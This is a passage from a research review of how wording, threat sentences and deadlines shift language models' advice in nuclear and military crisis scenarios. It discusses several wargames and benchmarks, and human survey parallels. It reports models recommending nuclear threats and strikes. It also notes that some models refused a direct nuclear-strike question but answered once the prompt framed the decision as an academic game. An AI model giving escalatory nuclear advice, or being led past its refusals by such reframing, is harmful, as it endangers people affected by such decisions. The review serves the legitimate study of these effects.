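Payne also ran the border dispute in French. The models chose MATCH in 68.8% of loss-frame answers and 56.7% of gain-frame answers, and ESCALATE in 6.4% of loss-frame answers and 3.3% of gain-frame answers. Most of the difference from the English results came from the gain version, where the models chose force much more often in French. Translation cut the average framing effect by more than half, even though the odds and options stayed the same.

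### Are military scenarios special?

Payne's results do not support his abstract's claim that military scenarios produce "far larger" framing effects than civilian ones. He scored the safe option 0, the middle option 1 and the riskiest option 2, then subtracted the average score under gain wording from the average under loss wording. A positive difference means the model took more risk under loss wording.

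| Scenario | Effect, lowest to highest model | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.40 to +1.84 | The score is tied | The team trails by 15 points |
| Border dispute | +0.24 to +0.64 | A chance to expand control of disputed land | A rival holds land that rightfully belongs to the state |
| Maritime crisis | +0.23 to +0.44 | A chance to consolidate claims to disputed waters | A rival holds waters that belong to the state |
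| Border dispute in French | −0.16 to +0.45 | As in English | As in English |
| Business merger | −0.24 to +0.12 | A chance to expand market share | The company is losing market share |
| Trade route | −0.36 to +0.08 | A chance to expand control of trade | The state is losing access to vital routes |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 | New fields offer growth | The industry is in decline, with layoffs |

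The sports scenario produced by far the largest effect. Its smallest result, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, was more than twice the largest geopolitical result. In the career scenario, the effect reversed in all five models and was about as large as the effect in the usual direction in the border dispute. Across all models, the effect averaged about +0.38 in the civilian scenarios and +0.22 in the geopolitical ones.

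Elsewhere in the paper, Payne stays closer to the data when he groups the military scenarios with the sporting one and suggests that the language of statecraft dampens extreme risk-taking. The results support a narrower claim about direction. In the maritime crisis and the two versions of the border dispute, 14 of the 15 model results were positive, whereas results differed in direction across the three civilian scenarios.

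Even that narrower claim runs into the last two columns of the table. In the sports scenario the loss version changes the facts. A coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left has no lead to protect, so a cautious style of play that suits a tied game is nearly useless. GPT-4o gave this reason in a published answer, arguing that the cautious option was "unlikely to alter the outcome". An adviser who ignored the score would be a bad one. (The model's reasoning has its own flaw, because the boldest option could at best stop the opponent scoring two more points, which would not win the game either.)

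The career scenario has the same problem, because someone whose industry is laying people off has a good reason to take a guaranteed job in a stable field. The models' caution under loss wording may therefore be an ordinary response to bad news, so the scenario is weak evidence about whether they would reverse the usual framing effect.

The gain and loss versions of the geopolitical scenarios also differ in content, as the full prompts in Payne's appendix show, even though State B's troops have done the same thing in both. In the loss version of the border dispute, the occupied land "rightfully" belongs to State A, which faces losing it permanently unless it acts decisively. In the gain version, State B's behaviour provides "justification" for State A to extend its authority over disputed regions. State A is therefore defending its own territory in one version and exploiting a crisis to acquire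 more in the other, a distinction that matters in law as well as strategy.

Loss framing also changes what the safe option means. In the gain version, negotiation gives the state half of a disputed region, while in the loss version it recovers half of the state's own land and, by implication, leaves the rest with the occupier. In one published answer to a loss version, o3 calculated that all three options had the same average value, but rejected negotiation because it "concedes half the area permanently" and described matching force as "legally defensible". In an answer to a gain version, it made the same calculation and chose to negotiate.

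The loss accounts in Payne's study combine a claim of ownership, a threat to sovereignty and a call for action, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The study is therefore better evidence of how models respond to complete accounts of a crisis than of how they respond to equivalent wordings. It still has practical value, because two officials who disagree about who owns a piece of land could each write one of these accounts in good faith, and the model's preferred policy would tend to follow the writer's view.

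### Cleaner tests of risky choice

Chandramouli and Gernand avoided most of these problems by keeping the background fixed and describing the same outcomes in terms of either what is lost or what survives. In one scenario, a storm threatens 600 units of municipal equipment, and the model chooses between losing 400 units for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of losing none. The other version keeps the storm and the numbers but describes the outcomes by what survives. All six models tended to gamble more under the loss wording. Because each of the four topics appeared in both wordings, differences between topics cannot explain this result.

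This supports the direction of Payne's result, with some qualifications. Rewording a scenario within the same frame changed the gap by 7 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, so a result from one scenario can mislead even when its two versions match.

The models could also read short cards about the options' costs, timing, reliability and other features before choosing. With four cards, the framing gap fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so some of GPT-4.1's improvement may come from new reasons for caution rather than a weaker framing effect.

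None of the six models reasoned at length before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand cite work by Ge and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording. Payne found no such advantage. In the border dispute, Claude Sonnet 4 showed an effect of +0.64 without extended thinking and +0.56 with it. The findings may be compatible. Careful reasoning can reveal that "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome, but Payne's two border disputes are different situations, so a model can reason carefully and still answer them differently.

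Loss framing usually shifts preference toward the risky option, but it can do the opposite even when the expected outcomes match. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of written advice. In the textbook framing problem, loss wording raised the average probability that Jev gave the risky option by 34 percentage points. In an adapted version of the problem, it lowered that probability by 11 points. Jev still favored the certain option in at least 97% of answers under every wording, so a test that recorded only its top choice would have missed almost all of the effect.

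### The mathematical control

Payne argues that language causes the effect, based on a further experiment in which he removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same three options in symbols. The loss version began below zero, at −3 in the example he prints, and the gain version began at zero. The models had to find the action with the highest expected value. When they could declare the options equal, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196. When Payne required a single choice, both models took the certain option in every valid answer, whatever the starting point.

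The framing effect vanished, but the prompt had nearly ruled it out by including the line V(Δ) = Δ, where Δ is the change from the starting position and V is the value of that change. Under this rule, two points are worth exactly twice as much as one, which is the definition of being neutral towards risk. A model that then reports no preference has solved the equation correctly, but its answer doesn't show what it would recommend without being told how to value the outcomes.

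The prompt also set the reference point at the starting value. Moving from −3 to −2.5 therefore counts as a gain of 0.5, just like moving from 0 to 0.5, and the loss version contains no losses. If the prompt had measured outcomes from zero, prospect theory would have predicted a switch from the certain option in the gain version to the long shot, by a small margin, in the loss version. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 value function and no decision weights, the certain option scores higher in the gain version, at 0.54 against 0.46, and the long shot scores higher in the loss version, at about −5.00 against −5.04.

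The symbolic control shows that two models can do the arithmetic and follow a stated rule. But it removed the story, the legal claims, the threat and the freedom to value outcomes all at once, so it does not show that language alone produces the effect. A stronger control would have kept the border dispute and used the same facts in both versions.

Models also do not reproduce every part of prospect theory. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* measured how heavily models weigh losses against equal gains in plain gambles.

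In a 2026 paper, estimates of loss aversion in models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that losses and gains carry equal weight. The figure for people is about 2. Weak loss aversion does not rule out a framing effect, because the switch between the safe and risky options in the disease problem does not depend on loss aversion.

### Why the two kinds of loss wording pull apart

The two main studies reached seemingly opposite results. Zhang and colleagues found that loss wording made models more cautious, while Payne found that it usually made them bolder in military crises. The results differ because the loss wording describes a different option in each study.

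Suppose a system recommends acting when acting looks better than holding back:

value of acting > value of holding back

Stating an action's failure rate makes the action less appealing by drawing attention to the chance that it won't work. When the starting position is a losing one, holding back or settling for a safe half-measure becomes less appealing, because either choice means accepting a loss.

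A single brief could easily state an option's chance of failure and also describe the situation as a loss, for example by giving the airlift a 20% chance of not succeeding and adding that the government is losing the capital. Neither study tested the two together. Their effects might partly cancel out, so a tester who changed both statements at once could wrongly conclude that the model's recommendations are stable.

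Research on people supports this account. Kühberger describes an experiment in which participants judged each option by itself. The wording changed their view of the sure option but had little effect on their view of the gamble. He suggests that risky-choice framing may be a special case of attribute framing, in which the attribute belongs to the sure option. It is unclear whether this holds for models, but asking them to rate each option separately would help to find out.

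Each result also has a human counterpart. The response to failure rates matches what psychologists call a valence-consistent shift. According to *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, people rate a course more favourably, and are more inclined to attend it, when they hear that 60% of students pass than when they hear that 40% fail. In *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, Barnes, Tobin and colleagues (2016) told people how often other researchers had replicated a finding. Whether they framed this as a success or failure rate affected people's attitudes more than the rate itself did.

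Doctors show this framing effect too, but GPT-4, an older model, showed it more strongly. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, asked models to answer medical questions in the role of 500 different clinicians. Petrova (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the prompt gave survival statistics and in 12% when it gave mortality statistics. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among physicians in earlier research. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect on the same question.

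People do not always change their decisions when their opinions become less favourable. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of studies on food, which found that framing had a large effect on attitudes (0.82 standard deviations) but almost none on intentions (0.05). In FRAMEBENCH-HPS, by contrast, the models changed their recommendations in about a third of cases, although their risk scores rose by only 0.29 points on average.

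The losing position in Payne's scenarios resembles the disease problem, in which people gamble more when the outcomes are described as deaths. The scenarios are even closer to Roblyer's airstrike experiment, in which losing influenced officers' early leanings, but this influence mostly faded once they read about the target. Payne's models received the situation and the options together and answered once, so his results cannot show whether further facts would have weakened the influence of losing on them too.

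### Own survival or everyone's

Wang and Zhang (2026) found a much larger gap with a voting problem in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine a vote in which everyone picks option A or option B. People who pick A always survive, while those who pick B die if too few others also pick it.

The models chose between A and B under two wordings. The first describes the outcomes for the individual: you will survive if you choose A, but you will die if you choose B and fewer than half of the voters do the same. The second describes the outcomes for the group: if more than half choose A, those who chose B will die, and if more than half choose B, everyone will survive. Each model answered each wording 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first wording and 68.8% of answers to the second.

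The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. For the three DeepSeek models, the share choosing B rose only from 25% to 35%, which could be due to chance. Some models often gave no usable choice. The Claude models, for example, did not pick an option in 70 of 280 answers to the first wording and 80 of 280 to the second.

The experiment is closest to emphasis framing, because the first wording stresses the reader's own safety and the second stresses everyone's. It differs from framing with a success rate or a losing position because both wordings mention survival and death, so neither is simply the gain version or the loss version. An equivalent policy choice might be whether to join a coalition that protects its members only if enough states take part. A brief could open with the country's own exposure or with what the coalition could achieve.

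Wang and Zhang call the wordings logically equivalent, and their table gives each voter the same fate under both. But the wordings match only if the reader fills in some gaps. If exactly half the voters choose B, the first wording implies that they live, while the second doesn't specify an outcome. The reader also has to infer from the second wording that A voters survive when A wins. The second wording mentions universal survival only for B, although everyone would also survive if everyone chose A.

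Another reason not to treat every changed vote as an error is that the danger of choosing B depends on what other people do. If all the voters have read the wording about the group, a model might reasonably expect more of them to choose B, which would make B safer. The airlift's chance of success, by contrast, is 80% however the drafter phrases it.

An exploratory comparison suggests that reasoning may reduce the effect of wording. When the wording was about the group, models chose B in 81.1% of answers without visible reasoning and 25.4% of answers with it. When the wording was about the individual, the figures were 5.4% and 0.3%. The gap between wordings was about 76 percentage points without visible reasoning and 25 with it. One possible explanation is that a model that works through the rules is more likely to identify A as safe in every case.

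## How threat wording changes advice

A brief can make the stakes of a crisis seem higher without mentioning gains, losses or odds. A drafter might add that analysts see the enemy's latest move as a threat to the nation's survival, or that some officials want to respond with a nuclear strike. The events in the brief stay the same, but the reader may become more willing to use force.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* is the most direct test of such sentences on language models. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

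### Two sentences added to a nuclear crisis

The benchmark includes 76 scenarios about how far to escalate a crisis. Two international relations specialists drew them from research on nuclear strategy and past disputes, then removed details that would identify a particular case. Each scenario leaves a blank for the acting state, which the model advises, and the researchers filled it with each eligible nuclear-armed state in turn. The model picks one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or the use of nuclear force.

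In one scenario, an adversary's conventional strikes have cut the acting state's nuclear arsenal to half its prewar size. A version with the United States as the acting state and China as the adversary adds one sentence saying that strategists think this "may be an existential threat to national interests", and another saying that some people are advocating a high-yield nuclear strike in response. Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons, partly because milder options might not convey the "existential nature" of the threat. The word "existential" also appears in the first added sentence, but a single answer cannot show whether that sentence changed the recommendation.

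Every escalation prompt has three versions. The baseline has no added sentences, while the other two add the survival sentence and mention a nuclear strike, either strategic or tactical. There are 1,972 prompts in each version. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time. The table shows how often they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and the change from the baseline in percentage points.

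| Model | No added sentences | Strategic-strike version | Tactical-strike version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8% | 24.0% (+8.3) | 21.2% (+5.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8% | 17.0% (+4.2) | 15.5% (+2.7) |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9% | 25.0% (+4.1) | 22.8% (+2.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.4% | 16.6% (+2.2) | 15.6% (+1.2) |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.9% | 9.6% (+1.7) | 7.5% (−0.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 10.7% (+1.1) | 9.4% (−0.2) |
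| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 13.2% (0.0) | 13.2% (0.0) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.3% | 9.8% (−0.5) | 9.0% (−1.3) |

The strategic-strike version significantly raised the rate at which DeepSeek, GPT and GLM chose a nuclear option, while the tactical-strike version did so only for DeepSeek. With the strategic-strike sentences, DeepSeek chose a nuclear option about 50% more often and GPT about a third more often.

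The other five models showed no significant change, but this doesn't show that the sentences had no effect on them. The researchers tightened their significance threshold because they made 24 comparisons. Without this correction, the 95% confidence intervals for Qwen, ERNIE and Claude in the strategic-strike version all lie just above zero. The evidence for no effect is stronger for Gemini, whose interval runs from about −1.5 to +1.4 points. However, Gemini's average could also stay the same if the sentences made it more forceful in some scenarios and less forceful in others.

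Nearly all of these nuclear choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude never chose it. A system that readily suggests nuclear threats is still worrying, because a leader who makes one may later feel bound to carry it out.

### Acting state and run-to-run variation

Changing the name of the acting state had a larger effect than adding the sentences. Averaged across models, the nuclear-option rate was 31.1% when the model advised North Korea, 19.9% for Pakistan and 9.6% for the United States. GLM's rate was 55% for North Korea and 13% for the United States. Claude's rate varied much less. It was 14% for North Korea and 8% for the United States, and was highest for Pakistan.

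This comparison uses the two extremes from nine states, which makes the acting state's influence look especially large. The rates for Britain and China differ by only 1.5 points, less than the average change of 2.6 points that the strategic-strike sentences produced. A difference between states is not automatically a mistake, because a country's name gives the model information about the country. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

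Each model's answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, and on 11% they included both a nuclear option and no escalation. The options changed order between runs, so the frame was not exactly the same each time, but order seems to have had little effect. Each position drew between 17% and 23% of a model's escalation answers, where an even spread would give 20%.

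The framing effect remains despite this instability, because each rate in the table rests on nearly 10,000 answers and much of the random variation averages out. But a staff officer who asks DeepSeek only once has about a one-in-six chance of getting a nuclear recommendation from the plain brief, and about a one-in-four chance after adding the strategic-strike sentences. If the officer ran each version once and got different answers, the officer could not tell whether the wording or chance was responsible.

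A model's inconsistency seems to explain only part of how much threat wording changes its answers. DeepSeek was the least consistent model and changed most, while Gemini was the most consistent and did not change on average. GPT and Claude both gave five identical answers on 47% of prompts, yet the strategic-strike sentences raised GPT's rate by 4.2 points and Claude's by 1.1.

### Emphasis or new information?

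The benchmark cannot show that the threat to survival caused any of these changes. The survival sentence always appears with a sentence about a nuclear strike, so the strike sentence could account for the whole effect. The benchmark also lacks a version with two bland sentences of similar length, which would show whether longer prompts alone change the answers.

Comparing the strategic-strike and tactical-strike versions helps only a little. DeepSeek and ERNIE chose nuclear options significantly more often with the strategic wording, by 2.8 and 2.1 points. But the typical sentences differ in more than the size of the weapon. The strategic one reads "Some decision makers are advocating for using a strategic nuclear strike", whereas the tactical one calls a strike "a possible option". The models may have responded to decision makers' support for a strike rather than to the type of strike.

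Even if the effects could be separated, it would be unclear how much of the change to count as a framing effect. Every version already lists a nuclear strike among the five options, so naming it again mostly adds emphasis. The survival sentence also mostly adds emphasis in scenarios where half the arsenal is already gone. In a milder crisis, that sentence adds new information, usually an assessment by analysts or strategists, and stronger advice could be a correct response to it.

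The specialists who wrote the sentences required each one to leave the event and the available policies unchanged. The sentences could still change how dangerous the event seemed, and the specialists chose only ones that could plausibly affect the decision. They wrote the sentences from theory instead of testing many phrasings and keeping the most powerful, so the results should not exaggerate the effect of typical threat wording. A stricter test of framing would state the danger to survival in both versions and change only how much the brief emphasizes it.

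The fixed options are another limit, because a real adviser could also suggest consulting an ally, sending a private message or waiting for better intelligence. When the researchers reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the benchmark's topics, most of the alternatives models gave combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

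### Expert teams and models in a Taiwan Strait crisis

The benchmark has no human answers to compare with the models', but an older wargame does. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) divided 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. In each simulated game, one model wrote a whole team's discussion and then its decisions. All three models are now old, so the results are useful mainly as history.

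The players advised the American president during a standoff between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew was trained. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The players then learned either that China wanted to escalate or that it wanted to preserve the status quo.

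China's posture changed the choices of the experts and all three models. The weapon's accuracy had no significant effect on any of them, and crew training affected only GPT-3.5. An adversary's intentions should matter to a decision about force, so the shared reaction to China's posture is a sign that the experts and models were responding to relevant information rather than to framing.

The other results are less secure. In Lamparth and colleagues' 2024 conference version, which included 107 experts and the two older models, the weapon's accuracy affected both models and crew training affected neither. In the updated version, GPT-3.5 was affected by crew training but not by the weapon's accuracy. The scenario details found to affect a model can evidently depend on the analysis, even when the game stays the same.

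The wargame also included a change closer to threat wording. Some briefings listed three priorities from the president, in order of importance: protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. Other briefings left the list out. In the conference version, including the list raised the share of games in which GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels by 17 percentage points. GPT-4 became 24 points less likely to tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon.

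These priorities are instructions, so a model should take them into account, and the list ranks lives above restraint. But the list also included an instruction to avoid escalation, and the models' rules of engagement still became looser. A drafter who adds a line about protecting the troops, meaning only to state the obvious, might get more aggressive advice.

Some striking changes in wording had no detectable effect. When the researchers described every simulated player as a strict pacifist in one test and as an aggressive sociopath in another, the decisions did not differ significantly. A system may therefore react to one phrase in a brief and ignore another that a human reader would consider far more important.

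Later experiments have found effects from other parts of the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models received the same nine rounds of a nuclear crisis and chose only the tenth move, on a scale from 0 to 10. Only the language varied. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

That experiment also required a change of frame, because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when asked directly. All nine answered when the prompt presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Wargame results may therefore describe advice that some of the same models would decline to give if an official asked for it plainly.

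A prompt can also make a model more coercive without mentioning danger. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about the sovereignty of Greenland in which every model became more escalatory when the scenario presented a live opportunity to acquire the territory. This included Claude Opus 4.7, the least escalatory model in the study.

### Does escalation come from the model or the game?

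If small additions to a prompt can have these effects, the design of a wargame might produce much of the aggression that researchers attribute to the models playing it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts work by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the opposing leaders of rival nuclear states, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games.

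League and Dawson, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, expected the same when they ran their own wargame for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a crisis over a long-disputed border. In the first version, the players set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.

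The third version set Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The players then used nuclear weapons. Giving Red better weapons had not led to that result.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot explain why their results differ from Payne's. Two differences in design could matter. Their players wrote moves in their own words, while Payne's chose from a menu, and Payne's game specified goals, which League and Dawson's first two versions did not. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a rival explanation based on training data, arguing that published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down.

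These explanations are compatible. A model could learn from strategic writing that showing resolve wins disputes, but act on that lesson only when prompted to win one. This would produce the same result in the third wargame.

The benchmark gives some reason to doubt that a menu of moves is enough by itself to lead models to nuclear use. Models choose how the state should proceed from five options, two of them nuclear, with no assigned goal. They chose no escalation in about 44% of answers and hardly ever chose nuclear use. Similarly, models in Payne's earlier border dispute picked from a menu and almost never took the most forceful option. But both tests involve a single decision. A long game against an opponent who responds might lead to nuclear use through repeated retaliation, even with no assigned goal.

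League and Dawson propose an experiment that would vary the form of the moves and the source of the goals separately, with one fixed model and one scenario. They estimate that it would take a few hundred runs. Researchers could easily add the benchmark's survival sentence as a third variable to test whether threat wording matters more once a player has orders to prevail.

In an advisory system, the wording of the objective deserves at least as much scrutiny as the description of the threat. Advice should depend on the user's objective, but a model may treat "resolve this on our terms" as a reason to reject any compromise when the official who wrote it meant it as a figure of speech.

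### How people respond to threats

Threat-rigidity theory, which comes from research on organisations, predicts that people under threat will take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on familiar responses. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature in *Old Habits Die Hard* and called for better studies of how the effects develop over time and across levels of an organisation.

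Not all experiments on individuals fit the theory that threat makes people rigid. In thesis research, Laycock exposed participants to a threat that was part of the decision task. As one might expect, they performed worse and took longer to improve. But they were also less likely to persist with one choice and more responsive to short-term rewards, which is nearly the opposite of rigidity.

Threat rigidity would not, in any case, predict which way a government will lean, because a government that falls back on familiar responses might repeat its usual deterrent threats or keep to a long-standing policy of restraint. Surveys about nuclear weapons give more direct evidence of the effect's direction.

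*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports experiments with 2,957 American adults, who read about a war with Iran that the United States expected to win. They chose between continuing the ground war and ending it with a nuclear strike on a city. The share who preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8% when the scenario gave no figure for American military deaths to 50% when 40,000 were expected. For a strike that would kill 2 million civilians, the share rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

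The expected number of deaths is a relevant fact, so the rise does not violate description invariance. But the rise suggests that danger to one's own side can overcome reluctance to use nuclear weapons. *Atomic Aversion*, an earlier survey experiment, likewise found that Americans became much more willing to use nuclear weapons when those weapons had a military advantage over conventional ones.

The researchers later showed everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. Among people who had first considered only the larger strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. The paper attributes this to comparison, since killing 100,000 people looks better beside killing 2 million. Part of the increase can be explained without this effect, because someone can consistently prefer the smaller strike to the ground war and the ground war to the larger strike.

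The other half of the sample had first considered only the smaller strike. When they saw all three options, 32.2% chose one of the nuclear ones. Both halves now had the same options and the same range of expected troop losses, yet their support for nuclear use differed by about 8 percentage points. With nearly 1,500 people in each half, chance is an unlikely explanation. What people had read first affected how acceptable a nuclear strike seemed.

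The benchmark's sentence about officials who favour a strike has a human parallel. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees in policy roles. Participants were notably more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a non-nuclear adversary when they read that the public strongly supported it. Experienced officials, like some models, may take other people's support for a strike as a reason to recommend one.

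There is less evidence about threats to a nation's survival. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people more willing to support extreme violence. Survey research in Israel has found more support for nuclear weapons among people who received such reminders. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* reports that Americans in the same research showed similar support for nuclear use in the face of an existential threat, so the Israeli results may not be due only to the country's history.

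Threatening language does not always have this effect. *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, from Peace Research Center Prague, reports a representative survey of Russians conducted after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when nuclear threats had become common in Russian public life. Support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries had stayed stable.

People are generally more willing to use nuclear weapons when their own side is in danger, and the benchmark's added sentences likewise moved three of eight models towards nuclear options. The sizes of these effects are not comparable, because the largest change in the American survey came from a casualty figure and respondents had to choose between a strike and a ground war. The models could choose to threaten instead, and did so in nearly all their nuclear answers. The benchmark's researchers want experts to answer the same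 scenarios. Giving those experts versions with and without the added sentences would test whether experienced readers discount a line about national survival or respond to it as strongly as DeepSeek did.

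## How deadlines and urgent wording change advice

A user can put an advisory system under time pressure in several ways. The officer asking about the airlift might add a real deadline, such as the airfield closing at 04:00, which can rightly change the advice. The officer might instead write "We need an answer now, every minute counts" without adding any facts. This urgent wording is a fair reason for a shorter answer, but it has no bearing on which option is better. The officer could also leave the prompt unchanged and set the system to answer within seconds, which gives the model less computation to work with.

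Experiments on deadlines and urgent wording often change more than one thing at once. "The window is closing" gives the reader information about timing and also sounds alarming, while a person racing a stopwatch has both a real deadline and less time to think. The most dramatic result on models and deadlines comes from a nuclear wargame that combined a real deadline with many other factors.

### The nuclear tournament

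For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The models led two nuclear powers, one with the better nuclear arsenal and the other with much larger conventional forces. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time.

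The models chose from 30 actions, which ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw a description of each action but not the score Payne gave it. Publicly raising the possibility of nuclear use scored 125, a limited nuclear strike 450, a threat against major cities 850, and full nuclear war 1,000. The side that acted more forcefully on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

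Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

| Model | Average action score, open-ended | Average action score, deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

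(The wins leave out games a model played against itself.)

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines than in open-ended games. The median of its highest score in each game rose from 175 to 900. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 100% of games, up from 17%, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Claude's win rate fell from 100% in open-ended games to 33% in games with deadlines.

GPT-5.2 was much more restrained than Claude and Gemini in the open-ended games, but it became about as aggressive as they were in the games with deadlines. Claude and Gemini acted about as forcefully with deadlines as without them, so the tournament does not show that deadlines make models in general more aggressive.

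Claude lost mostly to GPT-5.2. It won all three of their open-ended games but lost all three games with deadlines. In one of those losses, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

### Deadline or scenario?

Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines and the open-ended games. The open-ended games concerned a test of alliance leadership and a struggle between a rising and a declining power. The deadline games concerned a race for minerals, a military standoff, a plot to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear first strike. In a footnote, Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline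 the likely cause.

The prompts in his appendix weaken that argument. In the first-strike scenario, the model is told that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that success requires decisive nuclear action. The overthrow scenario mentions the nuclear taboo, then adds that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. In the standoff, one side is told that it is weaker in conventional forces and must rely on nuclear deterrence. Any of these statements could encourage nuclear use even without a deadline, and much milder sentences about national survival shifted some models' answers in the nuclear benchmark.

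The minerals scenario doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so it better isolates the deadline's effect. GPT-5.2's highest scores in its two games there were 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in open-ended games and 725 to 1,000 in the other deadline scenarios. The shift is still visible, but smaller. Even this scenario doesn't fully isolate the deadline, because it adds a rule that the leader at the deadline takes the entire mineral concession.

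The timing of the most extreme moves also suggests that the scenarios mattered more than the deadlines. In first-strike games with a 15-turn limit, Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war on turn 4 and GPT-5.2 reached it on turn 5. A brief that warns of imminent annihilation explains these moves better than a deadline ten turns away. Claude was more sceptical of the same scenario. It pointed out that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions.

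Some evidence suggests that the deadline mattered by itself. Payne reports that in early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 backed away from escalation even though its prompt stated that survival required striking first. It was also still trying to avoid nuclear use on turn 40 of a minerals game, long after the later version would have ended. These rounds are the closest to the comparison the study needs, but Payne gives no counts for them.

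A stronger test would give every model the same earlier moves, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* did, and change only the sentence stating how many rounds are left.

### Few games and random accidents

The win rates are uncertain because there were so few games. A simple test comparing 0 wins in 4 games with 6 in 8 gives a p-value of about 0.06, and the comparison for Claude gives the same figure. The rise in GPT-5.2's nuclear use, from one result in six to eight in eight, is much less likely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003), although the six include both sides of the game it played against itself. Payne also counts any action scoring 450 or more as tactical nuclear use. Threats against cities score higher than that, so some of these games may have involved a threat but no strike.

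GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because a random accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen. Accidents in the game had a 5% to 15% chance of raising a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, scored at 950, and an accident raised it one step. In the other, it chose several tactical strikes, scored at 725, and an accident raised them three steps. Replacing those two results with the actions it chose lowers its median peak in deadline games from 900 to about 790, so the accidents explain little of the overall shift.

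### When a late gamble makes sense

A player who is about to lose for good has a reason to take risks that would have been foolish earlier. Suppose winning a dispute is worth 100 points to a government and losing is worth nothing. Escalation offers a 40% chance of winning, but also a 10% chance of a disaster that costs 200 points:

value of escalating = 0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 20

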